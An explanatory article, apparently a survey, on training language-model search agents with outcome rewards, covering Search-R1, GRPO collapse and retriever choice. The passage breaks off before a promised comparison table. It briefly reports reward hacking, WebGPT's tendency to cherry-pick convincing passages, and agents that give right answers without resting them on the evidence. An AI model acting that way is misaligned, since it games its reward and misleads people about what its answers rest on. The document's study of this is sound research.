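# Reinforcement learning of search and evidence use with outcome rewards

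## Language models that search, and training by reward

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and then answers a question. Since early 2025, researchers have trained such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model sees no examples of good queries and gets no score for individual searches. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a finer-grained reward, calls this the dominant approach to training search agents after their initial training on text.

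A language model can answer many questions without searching, because training on a very large body of text encodes facts in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call what the model can recall from its weights its parametric memory, and an answer from that memory alone closed-book. Parametric memory is limited to what the training text contained, covers obscure subjects poorly, and does not include sources. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found signs of these gaps in the reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model, which wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average on hard science questions. Closed-book, the same model answered 53.8% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, but only 9.0% on MuSiQue, where each question requires combining two to four facts. Both figures use exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it equals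 a reference answer after minor text cleanup, and 0 otherwise.

### One retrieval or several

The older remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which uses a retriever, a program that takes a query and returns the best-matching passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. Some retrievers count shared words, while others compare numerical representations of meaning. Usually, the system sends the user's question to the retriever as the query, adds the top few passages to the model's prompt, and has the model answer. It retrieves only once, before the model does any reasoning.

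A single search using only the question works badly for a question like "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", an example from *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022). Lost Gravity is a roller coaster in a Dutch amusement park. The search finds a page about the ride, which names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not the manufacturer's country. A careless reader would wrongly answer the Netherlands, where the ride is located. Mack Rides is a German company, but a page about it shares almost no words with the question, so a retriever given only the question is unlikely to return it. The model has to read the first result, find the company's name and search for that.

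Questions of this kind are multi-hop questions: the answer requires joining facts from several documents. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, built one of the standard collections, with 112,779 questions. They showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. They call the linking item, here Mack Rides, the bridge entity. In a sample of 100 questions that they classified by hand, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity before taking the second step. Not every multi-hop question has this shape. To find out whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams, a model can search for both at once, because the question already names both. (Some of the collection is not really multi-hop, either. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 questions as mostly answerable from one paragraph.)

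Trivedi and colleagues handled the bridge with IRCoT, a system that alternates retrieval and reasoning. It retrieves paragraphs using the question, has the model write one sentence of reasoning, and uses that sentence as the next query. It adds the new paragraphs to the earlier ones and repeats until the reasoning reaches an answer or a step limit. With GPT-3, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the required paragraphs than a single retrieval did across four datasets. Answers improved on three of the four, by 7 to 13 points of F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

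Li and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with QwQ-32B-Preview and live web search. The figures below are exact-match percentages. Most questions in Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA require one fact, while those in the other four datasets require several.

| Setting | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
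| No search | 23.0 | 53.8 | 25.4 | 34.4 | 9.0 | 38.4 |
| One retrieval | 29.6 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 10.6 | 55.2 |
| Repeated search | 33.6 | 62.0 | 43.0 | 58.4 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
| Repeated search, results condensed | 34.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 58.0 | 16.6 | 56.0 |

On the two single-fact datasets, repeated search scores about the same on average as one retrieval (47.8 against 47.6). On the multi-hop datasets, it raises the average from 33.9 to 41.8, though most of the gain comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, and the score on Bamboogle falls slightly. When a searching model failed to produce a final answer, Li and colleagues substituted its closed-book answer, so the lower three rows include some answers produced without search.

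A model that searches repeatedly must decide when to search, what to search for, which results to keep and when to stop. A poor early decision can spoil every later step. Most of the history of search agents concerns how a model should learn to make these decisions.

### Demonstrations, labels and prompts

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used human demonstrations and preferences to teach GPT-3 to search the web and quote evidence. The model had a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage and stop. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to issue the same commands. This is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce examples token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Imitation alone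 is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it imitates, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 human choices between pairs of model answers and trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices.

Nakano and colleagues then used the reward model in two ways. They had the system write up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score, and they used reinforcement learning to train the browsing model itself to score higher. The first method worked better. For the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained further with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that one reason is that reinforcement learning easily over-optimizes a learned reward model, raising the predicted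 score without an equal improvement in the answers. People preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues saw a second weakness, which matters more here. People judged each answer using the passages the model had quoted, which rewards a model for picking passages that look convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. The researchers wrote that their procedure encourages this cherry-picking and that they already saw early signs of it.

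Two years later, in *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced the human browsing with labelled text. They objected to systems that fetch a fixed number of passages for every request, whether or not it needs them. Their model writes special tokens to mark whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence just written, and how useful the response is. They trained a smaller critic model on between 4,000 and 20,000 GPT-4-generated examples of each judgement, then used the critic to insert the tokens throughout a training corpus. The final model learned from that corpus by ordinary next-token prediction. Unlike most later systems, Self-RAG was explicitly trained to judge whether passages support what it writes. But it learned when to search from GPT-4's labels of whether a search would help, and its training never tested whether searching led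 to a better answer.

Search-o1, released in January 2025, used no new training. Li and colleagues instructed a model that already reasoned at length to write a query between two markers whenever it lacked a fact. The system then paused the model, ran the search and inserted the result. Because web pages are long and full of irrelevant text, the same model first condensed them in a separate pass, taking into account the reasoning so far (the last row of the table). Prompting can only draw out skills the model already has. Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without the long-reasoning training, did no better on graduate-level science questions when it controlled its own searches (47.0%) than with a single retrieval (47.5%).

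### Answers that a program can check

Research on mathematics and programming changed the field. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations of reasoning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded solutions whose final answer matched the known one or whose code passed tests. It added a second rule-based reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Training made solutions that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. The solutions grew longer, and the model began to check its own work and try alternatives, although neither was explicitly rewarded.

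Apart from the formatting reward, this is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A fixed rule for comparing answers is harder to exploit in this way than another network's judgement. They attribute the result to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and doubt that large-scale human annotation was what had been missing. They list DeepSeek-R1's inability to use a search engine among its limitations, and add that a training environment for tools would not be hard to build.

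Within weeks, others had built systems that learned to search this way. Factual questions suit the method because datasets such as HotpotQA include short reference answers that a program can compare with the model's. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as an extension of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model can use a search engine while it reasons, and it is rewarded only for its final answer. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also cites DeepSeek-R1 and gives the model no reasoning steps to imitate. R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher appeared that same spring.

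Reinforcement learning removed two practical obstacles to training language models to search. The first was that good demonstrations of search are expensive to collect in quantity, and reinforcement learning does not need them. The second, as Jin and colleagues point out, was that a search engine is not differentiable. There is no way to calculate how a slight change in the model's weights would alter the list of results, so ordinary training cannot pass its corrections back through the search. Reinforcement learning needs only the final score and the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, including its search queries.

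Outcome rewards are a very coarse signal. One number at the end applies to every step of the attempt, as Chen and colleagues complain, so a useless query in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the query that found the answer.

### Right answers that do not rest on the evidence

Suppose a model trained in this way answers "Germany" to the question about Lost Gravity. It may have found Mack Rides with one search and the company's country with a second. It may also have recalled the answer from its weights, so that its searches contributed nothing. Or it may have found the name Mack Rides, skipped the second search, and either remembered the country or guessed it from the sound of the name. Exact match gives each attempt a reward of 1, and training then makes each more likely. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model used the evidence, and rewarding correct answers does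 not specifically train it to do so.

Well before search systems were trained by reward, better retrieval did not always lead to better answers. On the fourth dataset that Trivedi and colleagues tested, IRCoT raised GPT-3's retrieval of the right paragraphs by 21 points but did not improve its answers. GPT-3 did about as well on that dataset with no retrieval, and they suspect that it already had the relevant facts.

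The most direct test used agents that analyse biological datasets and receive the same kind of score as search agents. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells and edited the data files, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or changing the data to support a different option. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. Only 41% of their attempts passed a stricter test, in which the agent also had to change or qualify its answer when the evidence was removed and switch options when the data supported a different one. One agent noticed that the gene in question, PECAM1, was missing from the file but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

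Multiple choice makes this easier than it would be for a search agent, which usually has to produce the answer unaided, but the logical point still holds. Zhang and Li show that for any single run, one can describe two agents that behave identically in that run, although one would have followed changed evidence and the other would have ignored it. Any score computed from the run alone is the same for both agents, even if the scorer reads every step. This applies to outcome rewards, and also to rewards for individual steps if they are computed from only the original run.

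How much this matters depends on how often a model can answer from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares several agents on 830 questions that call for long searches. On 366 of them, some agents retrieved the necessary evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Answering from memory is therefore a minor concern on questions this hard, and the larger loss comes from agents that retrieved the evidence but still answered incorrectly about a quarter of the time. The early reward-trained systems were tested on easier questions. Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on seven datasets, including all six in the table above. QwQ-32B-Preview, without search, had already answered between 9% and 54% of the questions in each of those six correctly.

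## The training loop, from question to weight update

Search-R1 trains a model on rollouts, which are complete attempts at a question, made up of the model's reasoning, its queries, the search results and the final answer. Each training step collects and scores several hundred rollouts, then updates the model's weights. Many later systems use a version of this loop.

### One rollout, step by step

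A rollout starts with a fixed prompt. It tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags whenever it receives new information, to write a query inside a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and to write the answer inside a third pair once it needs no more information. The prompt allows any number of searches. Jin and colleagues gave no advice on how to search or when to double-check, so that any strategy would have to come from training.

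The model then writes one token at a time until it closes a query or an answer. When it closes a query, the surrounding software sends the text to the retriever and pastes the top three passages into the rollout. The model continues from there, with the passages now part of what it reads. When it closes an answer, the rollout ends. If it stops without doing either, the software adds the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model try again. The published algorithm allows four such actions in total. (Some of the published examples contain four searches and then an answer, so in practice the limit seems to apply to searches.)

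One of those examples is the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The trained model searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It now had the answer, but it searched for the location of McComb, Mississippi before responding. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification. The model wrote that it still had to find out which city and state that was, which looks more like confusion. A model trained in the same way but without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston.

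### What training maximizes

The rollout about the fragrance earns the full exact-match reward of 1. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, Search-R1 gives no extra reward for correct formatting. Training tries to maximize this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The average covers the training questions and the rollouts the current model produces with the search engine. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from their values at the start of training. Subtracting it discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour to gain reward. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty.

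*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, estimates the divergence at each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the trained model. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. Search-R1 sets β to 0.001, so the penalty for this token is about 0.0002, which is small next to a reward of 1. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, forty times as large.

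To turn rewards into weight changes, the software gives each token that the model wrote an advantage, A. This number says how much better or worse things went than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The token contributes the following to the objective:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. The two differ because Search-R1 splits each batch of 512 into two halves, and the update from the first half changes the model before the second half is used. Search-R1 sets ε to 0.2, so the clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. The formula therefore gives no incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has become 20% more likely, or to lower that of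 a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely.

Clipping limits the change in a token's probability in only one direction. If other updates make a token in a successful rollout less likely, clipping does not prevent this, which becomes important when training collapses.

### How PPO and GRPO assign credit

Search-R1 can use either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both use the clipped formula but calculate the advantage differently.

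PPO trains a second model, called the critic or value model, to read an unfinished rollout and predict its final reward. With Search-R1's settings, and ignoring the drift penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of the fragrance question, 0.6 once the singer's name appears, and 0.95 once her birthplace does. If the final reward is 1, the first query gets an advantage of 0.7, the second 0.4, and the unnecessary third only 0.05. In a failed rollout, the tokens written after the prediction had risen would get the most negative advantages.

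This works only as well as the critic predicts, and the critic has to learn from a single score at the end of each rollout. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 with several algorithms. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO searched about twice per question whether the question required one fact (1.96 searches) or several (1.98). The model trained with GRPO searched 1.03 times on single-fact questions and 1.84 times on multi-fact questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the PPO result to a biased critic that fails to penalize redundant searches.

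The critic is also expensive, since it is usually about as large as the model it evaluates. GRPO does without it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this cuts the number of models in memory from three to two: the one in training and the starting model. GRPO takes its baseline from other attempts at the same question. It samples a group of rollouts and gives rollout i this advantage:

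Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation instead, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If three of the four had succeeded, each success would get +0.58 and the single failure −1.73. The rarer result always gets the value farther from zero. Search-R1 uses groups of five, where a lone success gets +2 and each failure −0.5.

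If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about searching or answering from that question, and only the drift penalty still affects the weights. This happens when a question is so hard that every attempt fails, or so easy that every attempt succeeds, for instance from memory. It can become more common as a model improves and its attempts grow more alike. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that in experiments with agents that operate phone apps, groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to increase.

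The model learns from groups with mixed rewards, but what it learns may have little to do with searching. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined 9,000 training questions. For 3,321 of them, at least one annotated supporting document was missing from the collection that the model searched. The model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It was right every time on 831, so those groups had no effect. The other 866, almost 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong answers and therefore changed the weights. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of the right answers were guesses from memory. Some may have come from other pages that stated the same fact, but in either case GRPO reinforced whatever queries the successful rollouts contained.

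GRPO gives the same advantage to every token that the model wrote in a rollout, so it would reinforce the unnecessary third query about the fragrance as strongly as the first two. It can also make useful steps in failed rollouts less likely. Another of Jin and colleagues' examples asks for the title of Weezer's debut album. The model's one search returned a passage saying that the album was self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". The model repeated both facts in its reasoning and then answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was "The Blue Album". If another attempt in the same GRPO group had given the reference answer, training would have made this useful query less likely.

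Much of this noise cancels out over thousands of rollouts. A query that makes no difference should appear about as often in failures as in successes, while one that helps appears more often in successes. But if a model tends to make a redundant check only after finding the answer, the check appears mostly in successful rollouts, and training can reinforce it.

### Leaving the retrieved text out of the loss

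A Search-R1 rollout also contains text that the model did not write. Each search can add up to 500 tokens of Wikipedia, so retrieved passages may make up most of the rollout. If training treated these tokens like the model's own, a successful rollout would train the model to produce the Wikipedia passages in it and a failed one would train it to avoid them, neither of which is related to searching well.

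Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out of both the clipped objective and the drift penalty. The passages stay in the model's context and influence everything it writes afterwards, but the update changes only the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

To test the mask, they trained the same models with and without it, using PPO. Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average exact-match score over seven test sets from 34.3% to 43.1%, with gains on every set. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 26.2% to 30.3%, but slightly lowered its scores on the two hardest sets, MuSiQue (from 5.3% to 4.9%) and Bamboogle (from 10.4% to 8.8%). Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the drop there is two answers.

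### What Search-R1 scored

Jin and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used both the base versions, trained only to continue text, and the instruct versions, trained further to follow instructions. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia through E5, a retriever that matches text by meaning. Training with PPO ran for 500 steps on eight H100 processors.

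Five of the seven test sets supplied no training questions: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about entities, many of them obscure), 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The table gives exact-match percentages for the 7-billion-parameter models. All the retrieval methods used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same retriever, with three passages per search.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
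|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| One retrieval | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 47.8 | 30.1 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Search-o1 | 15.1 | 44.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8 | 35.4 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 25.9 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.7 |
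| Reward training, no search (base) | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 (base) | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 39.3 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 38.5 |

The paper's headline 41% relative improvement compares Search-R1's 43.1 with the 30.4 for a single retrieval. The gains are larger on the four multi-hop sets (13 to 22 points) than on TriviaQA and PopQA (5 to 7 points), as you would expect if the model had learned to follow one search with another. IRCoT and Search-o1, which prompt an untrained model to search repeatedly, do worse on average than a single retrieval, so a model of this size needs training before repeated searching helps.

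The row for reward training without search gives a stricter comparison. This model learned from the same questions with the same kind of reward, and it gained 9.5 points over direct answering without seeing any documents. Some of that gain probably comes from better recall or reasoning, and some may come from phrasing answers more like the references. Search-R1 presumably benefits in the same ways, so the 15.5-point gap between the two trained base models is a better measure of what search adds. With 14 billion parameters, reward training without search scores 35.7, compared with 28.1 for one retrieval and 47.9 for Search-R1.

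The smallest base model learned much less about multi-step search. Search-R1 averaged 30.3 with this model, compared with 27.0 for a single retrieval, and the two methods scored almost the same on MuSiQue (4.9 and 4.7) and Bamboogle (8.8 and 8.0). Xu and colleagues found a likely reason. The 3-billion-parameter models they trained learned to search exactly once, regardless of the algorithm or how complex the question was.

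The larger base model did learn to search more. Its rollouts became shorter during the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler words, and then both the number of searches and the reward rose.

Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce Search-R1's published scores. Their retrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3, against 43.1 for the published base model, and their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9, against 30.3. These gaps are much smaller than the gain over a single retrieval, but they are as large as many of the improvements that later papers claim over Search-R1.

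### Why GRPO training collapses

Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO, because PPO's critic needs time before its predictions are useful. But after many steps, GRPO's reward collapsed, while PPO's stayed stable. When a run collapsed, they used the last good checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so their GRPO scores come from models saved before the collapse. *SearchGym* (2026) plots Search-R1's public training logs, which also show large swings followed by collapse.

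In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed explanation of the collapse. GRPO is supposed to make correct rollouts more likely, but they found that the probability of these rollouts often stops rising or even falls. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

GRPO can make correct rollouts less likely, partly because they can be almost identical to incorrect ones. Deng and colleagues show two attempts at the question "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?", which concerns Australian rugby league. Both attempts made nearly the same search and retrieved pages about the same match, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned a reward of 1, while the other answered "North Queensland" and earned 0. GRPO then raised the probability of the first attempt's query and lowered that of the second's. Because the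 network processes the two queries in almost the same way, lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

These upward and downward pushes need not balance, because their size also depends on the probability the model gave each token. Changing the score of a token with probability p has an effect proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.9 for a token at 10%. A failed rollout with many unlikely tokens can therefore push probabilities down more than a successful rollout with mostly likely tokens pushes them up.

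Search makes both problems worse. A model learns to write a good first query before it learns to use the results, so more and more failed rollouts begin with a good search. By step 140 of one run, the first search in about 60% of incorrect rollouts returned the same documents as the first search in a correct rollout. The inserted passages also differ from anything the model would write, and Deng and colleagues found that the model's own words became less probable with each round of search.

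The collapse has three phases. At first the reward rises while the probability of correct rollouts stays flat. Then, between roughly steps 60 and 120 in Deng and colleagues' main example, that probability slowly falls while the reward keeps rising. Finally the probability drops sharply, the updates become enormous, and the reward falls. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral, in which less probable rollouts cause larger updates, which make correct rollouts even less probable. Late in the process the model begins to write nonsense. When asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, it wrote a long stretch of unrelated words, searched, and then answered "The first-person narrator".

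To isolate the effect, they took the first 50 training questions, kept those with both correct and incorrect rollouts, and applied a single GRPO update for each question separately. They then measured how the probability of the correct rollouts changed. By training steps 120 to 140, it fell for more than half of the questions. The exact share is uncertain because the sample was small, but the test shows directly that a GRPO update can make correct rollouts less likely.

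Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. It applies only to rollouts with an advantage of zero or more. For each action in such a rollout, meaning one stretch of the model's text between search results, the software checks whether the update has made the action as a whole less likely. If so, it adds up the loss in log-probability over the tokens that became less likely:

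penalty = sum of max(0, ln p(before) − ln p(after))

It then averages over tokens and multiplies the result by a weight, usually 0.2. With no penalty, training collapsed around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and 0.2 prevented it for the 500 steps shown. The next table compares average exact-match percentages on the seven test sets. Deng and colleagues took the GRPO and PPO figures from Jin and colleagues.

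| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 31.2 | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| 3B instruct | 33.6 | 32.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B base | 35.0 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| 7B instruct | 39.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |

Deng and colleagues report a 37% relative gain for the 7B base model, but they compare LLDS with a run cut short by collapse. The gain over PPO is 4.9 points. The 3B base model still searched only once per question. When Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty on answer tokens, so that it protected early answers less, the model began to search more than twice per question and its average score rose to 44.0.

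Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, give a different account, based on ρ, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If a good token in a successful rollout becomes much less likely, ρ approaches zero. Since the update is proportional to ρ, the model barely learns from that token and can't make it likely again. Their remedy penalizes tokens in successful rollouts whenever ρ falls below 1, meaning the token has become less likely. This is almost the same as a simpler version of LLDS that Deng and colleagues had tested, which works token by token without first checking the whole action. The average for the 3B instruct model is also nearly the same, 44.2, although Li and colleagues used a different reward. The success of these penalties therefore doesn't show which account of the cause is right.

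Evidence from an older algorithm, REINFORCE, fits Deng and colleagues' emphasis on failed rollouts. In its basic form, REINFORCE uses the reward as the advantage, with no baseline. A failed rollout then has an advantage of zero, so training never directly lowers the probability of its tokens. When Jin and colleagues reduced GRPO's group to a single rollout, which turns it into REINFORCE, training became more stable and the 7B base model averaged 41.0, compared with 35.0 for groups of five. Xu and colleagues also found REINFORCE stable and GRPO prone to collapse, but they attribute the difference to noisy group averages. Neither team tested whether the difference came from lowering the probability of tokens in failed rollouts.

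Training can collapse with PPO as well as GRPO. Xu and colleagues saw this when they used PPO with Search-R1's original prompt, which requires reasoning before each action. Late in training, the model began to produce more and more empty or repetitive reasoning tags. In the ten steps before one collapse, the number of tags correlated with reward (0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run), so training may have reinforced the tags themselves. Removing the instruction to reason made training stable and raised the 7B model's average score from 40.3 to 42.2.

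*S³-R1* (2026) combines several safeguards. It raises the upper clipping limit so that rare but useful tokens can gain more probability, adds a bonus for varied output, and caps the size of negative updates. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) objects that the penalty Deng and colleagues proposed may limit exploration by protecting successful rollouts too strongly, since a model that can't make its current successful searches less likely has less room to try different ones.

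## The search engine used in training

Search-R1 trained its models with a search engine over a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the same query always returns the same passages. Other systems train on the live web, where people would use such an agent. A third option is to have a language model write the search results. The choice affects how much training costs. It also affects what the model learns, because the search results help determine which rollouts succeed.

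The table compares the three. Its prices come from Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, and Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*.

| Environment | What the model sees | Cost per 1,000 searches | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Wikipedia index | A few short passages | Only the cost of running the retriever | Missing and outdated pages |
| Live web | Titles, addresses and snippets, then extracts from pages | About $1 to $9, plus the cost of reading pages | Irrelevant results, blocked pages, pages that change |
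| Simulated search engine | Five invented documents of about 30 words each | About $0.28 to $1.11 in processor time | Invented facts |

### What a bad search engine teaches

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with each of four retrievers, using PPO and the same copy of Wikipedia. One retriever returned random passages. BM25 ranked passages by the words they shared with the query. The other two used E5, which matches by meaning. One compared the query with every passage, as Search-R1 does, and the other used a faster approximate search that can miss the best match.

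| Retriever | Recall (%) | Exact match (%) | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.0 | 24.1 | Quickly stops |
| BM25 | 17.6 | 35.2 | Gradually increases |
| E5, approximate | 26.1 | 37.9 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 30.4 | 43.0 | Moderate |

Recall measures how much of the relevant material the retriever finds. Both percentages are averages over the seven test sets from the Search-R1 experiments. Switching from approximate to exact search raised the score by 5 points by itself. Which retriever scores higher also depends on the questions. BM25 beat approximate E5 on HotpotQA (40.4 against 37.2) but scored far lower on Natural Questions (34.1 against 46.8).

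When trained with BM25, the model learned to search more often. Jin and colleagues interpret this as compensating for poor results with further, refined queries. When the search engine returned random passages, the model learned not to search, and its final score was 24.1. This is close to the 27.6 that Search-R1's developers obtained by training the same base model with rewards but no search engine.

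If the search engine returns random passages, training can teach the model to stop searching. Random passages almost never help, and they may do slight harm by distracting the model or using up its limited number of actions. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the early rollouts search and half answer directly, and that 20% of the searching rollouts succeed compared with 24% of the others. The average reward is then 0.22, so searching has an average advantage of −0.02 and answering directly has one of +0.02. Over thousands of rollouts, this small difference steadily makes searching less likely. If the search engine were later repaired, a model that had almost stopped searching would be slow to start again, because it would rarely produce a search to reward.

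An index that lacks some of the needed documents does subtler damage. As the previous section described, many training questions concern documents missing from the 2018 Wikipedia collection, so correct answers to them may be guesses from memory. Zhao and colleagues found 295,331 missing supporting documents across three multi-hop datasets and added them to the collection. Models trained with the repaired collection scored 2 to 6 points higher on the same tests than models trained with the original, a larger gap than those between the four training methods they compared. When they instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of collection changed scores by about one point or less, so the damage came mainly from rewarding answers to questions whose evidence the model could not find.

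Jin and colleagues also changed the retriever after training. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, the model trained with BM25 scored 28.0% with BM25, 42.4% with exact E5 and 49.6% with Google. The model trained with exact E5 scored 31.2%, 42.4% and 56.0% with the same three retrievers. Averaged over the three trained models, switching from BM25 to Google raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 25.4% to 58.2%. The switch barely changed accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (29.5% to 31.3%).

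A model that learned to search with a mediocre engine can make good use of a better one, and the engine available during the test often matters more than the one used in training. This complicates comparisons between systems tested with different engines, including the comparison behind the best-known argument for training on the live web.

### DeepResearcher and the live web

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepResearcher* that a fixed index makes training unrealistically easy, because it is clean and is assumed to contain every answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the live web, with up to ten tool calls per rollout. Each search returned ten results, each with a title, URL and snippet, and the model could then choose which pages to read.

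A separate agent reads the pages. It splits long pages into segments and reads them in order. After each segment, it adds anything relevant to a short-term memory and decides whether to continue, move to another page or stop. If the first segments are mostly irrelevant, it skips the rest of the page. When it finishes, it returns its notes to the model in training. This keeps most web page clutter out of the rollout, but the model sees only what the reading agent extracted.

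Training on the live web also creates engineering problems. Each step uses 256 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, so 4,096 rollouts may send requests at about the same time. Zheng and colleagues spread these requests over 50 servers. Some websites block automated visitors or return irrelevant text, and search providers limit the number of requests per second, so the software retries failed requests. It also stores search results for a set period, such as seven days, and reuses them for identical queries. The 80,000 training questions came from four datasets, excluding those the model could already answer without searching.

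The table compares DeepResearcher with the published versions of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher by the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. DeepResearcher's training data came from the first four datasets.

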